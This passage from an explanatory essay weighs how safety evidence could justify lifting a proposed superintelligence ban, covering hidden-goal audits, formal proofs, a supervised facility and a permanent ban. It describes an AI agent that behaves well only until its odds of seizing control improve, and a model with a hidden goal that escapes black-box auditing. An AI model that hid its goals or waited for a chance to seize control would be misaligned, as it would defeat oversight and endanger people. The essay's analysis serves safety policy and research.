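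The agent in the earlier example shows why that is difficult. Suppose it counts rewards over 10,000 days but has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing control. The attempt is worth 50 units and good behaviour is worth 100, so it behaves. When its chance of success rises to 5 per cent, the attempt is worth 500, so it makes the attempt even though its goal has not changed. Researchers would therefore see a long record of good behaviour from weaker agents whether or not the stronger one was safe.

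Researchers would need to learn why a system behaves well, for example by examining its internal computations. They could test their methods on models that somebody has deliberately given a hidden goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Three of four teams found the goal. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging, but the model was not trying to defeat a skilled investigation, as a superintelligence might.

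A ban can also obstruct this research. Giving a model a hidden goal involves fine-tuning it, which the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid during the pause for any system above the threshold. Unless the final rules exempted such experiments, researchers would have to use smaller models, which would provide weaker evidence about the systems the ban is meant to address.

### Formal proof

A proof could cover situations that no tester has tried, including ones in which the system has a real opportunity to cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out how this might work in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio and Russell also helped to write. Their approach has three parts:

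- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

Engineers could build and verify a checker before an AI is trained, even though nobody can prove what a particular set of weights will do before those weights exist. For example, if an AI controlled a chemical plant, the checker would approve each proposed action only if there were a proof that the temperature would stay within a safe range. Otherwise, a simple backup controller would take over. The guarantee depends on the checker and the backup, so the engineers do not need to know how capable the AI will be.

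This works best where engineers can write down the dangers and control every action. A chemical plant, for example, has a limited number of valves and well-understood chemistry. A general-purpose agent that talks to people and writes software can affect the world in far more ways, and there is no accepted mathematical definition of disempowering humanity.

Possible errors in the world model can easily make the overall risk much higher than the limit given in the proof. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model leaves out something important. If the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent in that case, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit in the proof.

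Another obstacle is the amount of work a proof takes. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Programmers had written that code with the proof in mind, whereas nobody designs the individual weights of a neural network. AI systems may greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, but people would still have to judge whether the world model and the specification were right.

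To lift a ban on training, a proof would also have to cover the training itself. The chemical plant's checker would not stop a thief from copying the weights and running the model without the checker. The developer would need either to contain the model securely throughout the training run or to use a training method that could be shown to produce only systems that are safe without a checker.

### A supervised exception

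Governments could forbid superintelligence everywhere except in one closely supervised facility. Smallpox offers a precedent. After the disease was eradicated, countries destroyed or gave up their stocks of the virus, and the World Health Organization authorised only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, to keep it for approved research.

An exception of this kind would answer the complaint that the ban stops anyone from gathering evidence of safety, but it would mean building the very system the ban exists to prevent. Its supporters would have to show that containment would hold against a superintelligence, which would be much harder to contain than the next frontier model. They would also have to design that containment before knowing what the system could do, whereas virologists knew what smallpox could do before they locked it away.

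They would also have to show that the experiments would be informative. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent behind perfect barriers has nothing to gain by misbehaving, so its good behavior there is little evidence of how it would act elsewhere. The facility could instead advance in small steps and stop at the first sign of danger, but that again depends on precursors appearing in time.

Ball's worry about power would remain even if the experiments were safe. Whoever ran the facility would be the first to have a superintelligence, and would also help decide when others could build one. It would help if one body ran the experiments and another, answerable to many governments, judged the results.

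### A ban that is meant to last

Some supporters may be content with a permanent ban. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains no test that would make a biological weapon acceptable, and few people regard this as a flaw. The Sanders and Casar bill treats superintelligence in much the same way. Its ban is permanent, and Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only a new act of Congress could reverse it.

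The comparison with weapons holds only if superintelligence is undesirable in itself or can never be made safe enough. A biological weapon is useful mainly for causing harm, while a safe superintelligence might cure diseases. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to show that the risk outweighs such benefits, or that less powerful AI could provide most of them. Casar takes the second view at least in part, since he said his bill would not pause all AI and welcomed AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

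They also have to show that the ban would hold. Critics made the familiar argument in The Standard that slowing development in the United States could weaken its competitiveness. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, and MIRI's treaty would itself be one. In either case, enforcement would become harder as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to build a forbidden system. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and a ban that at first affected a few large companies could eventually require supervision of ordinary universities and businesses.
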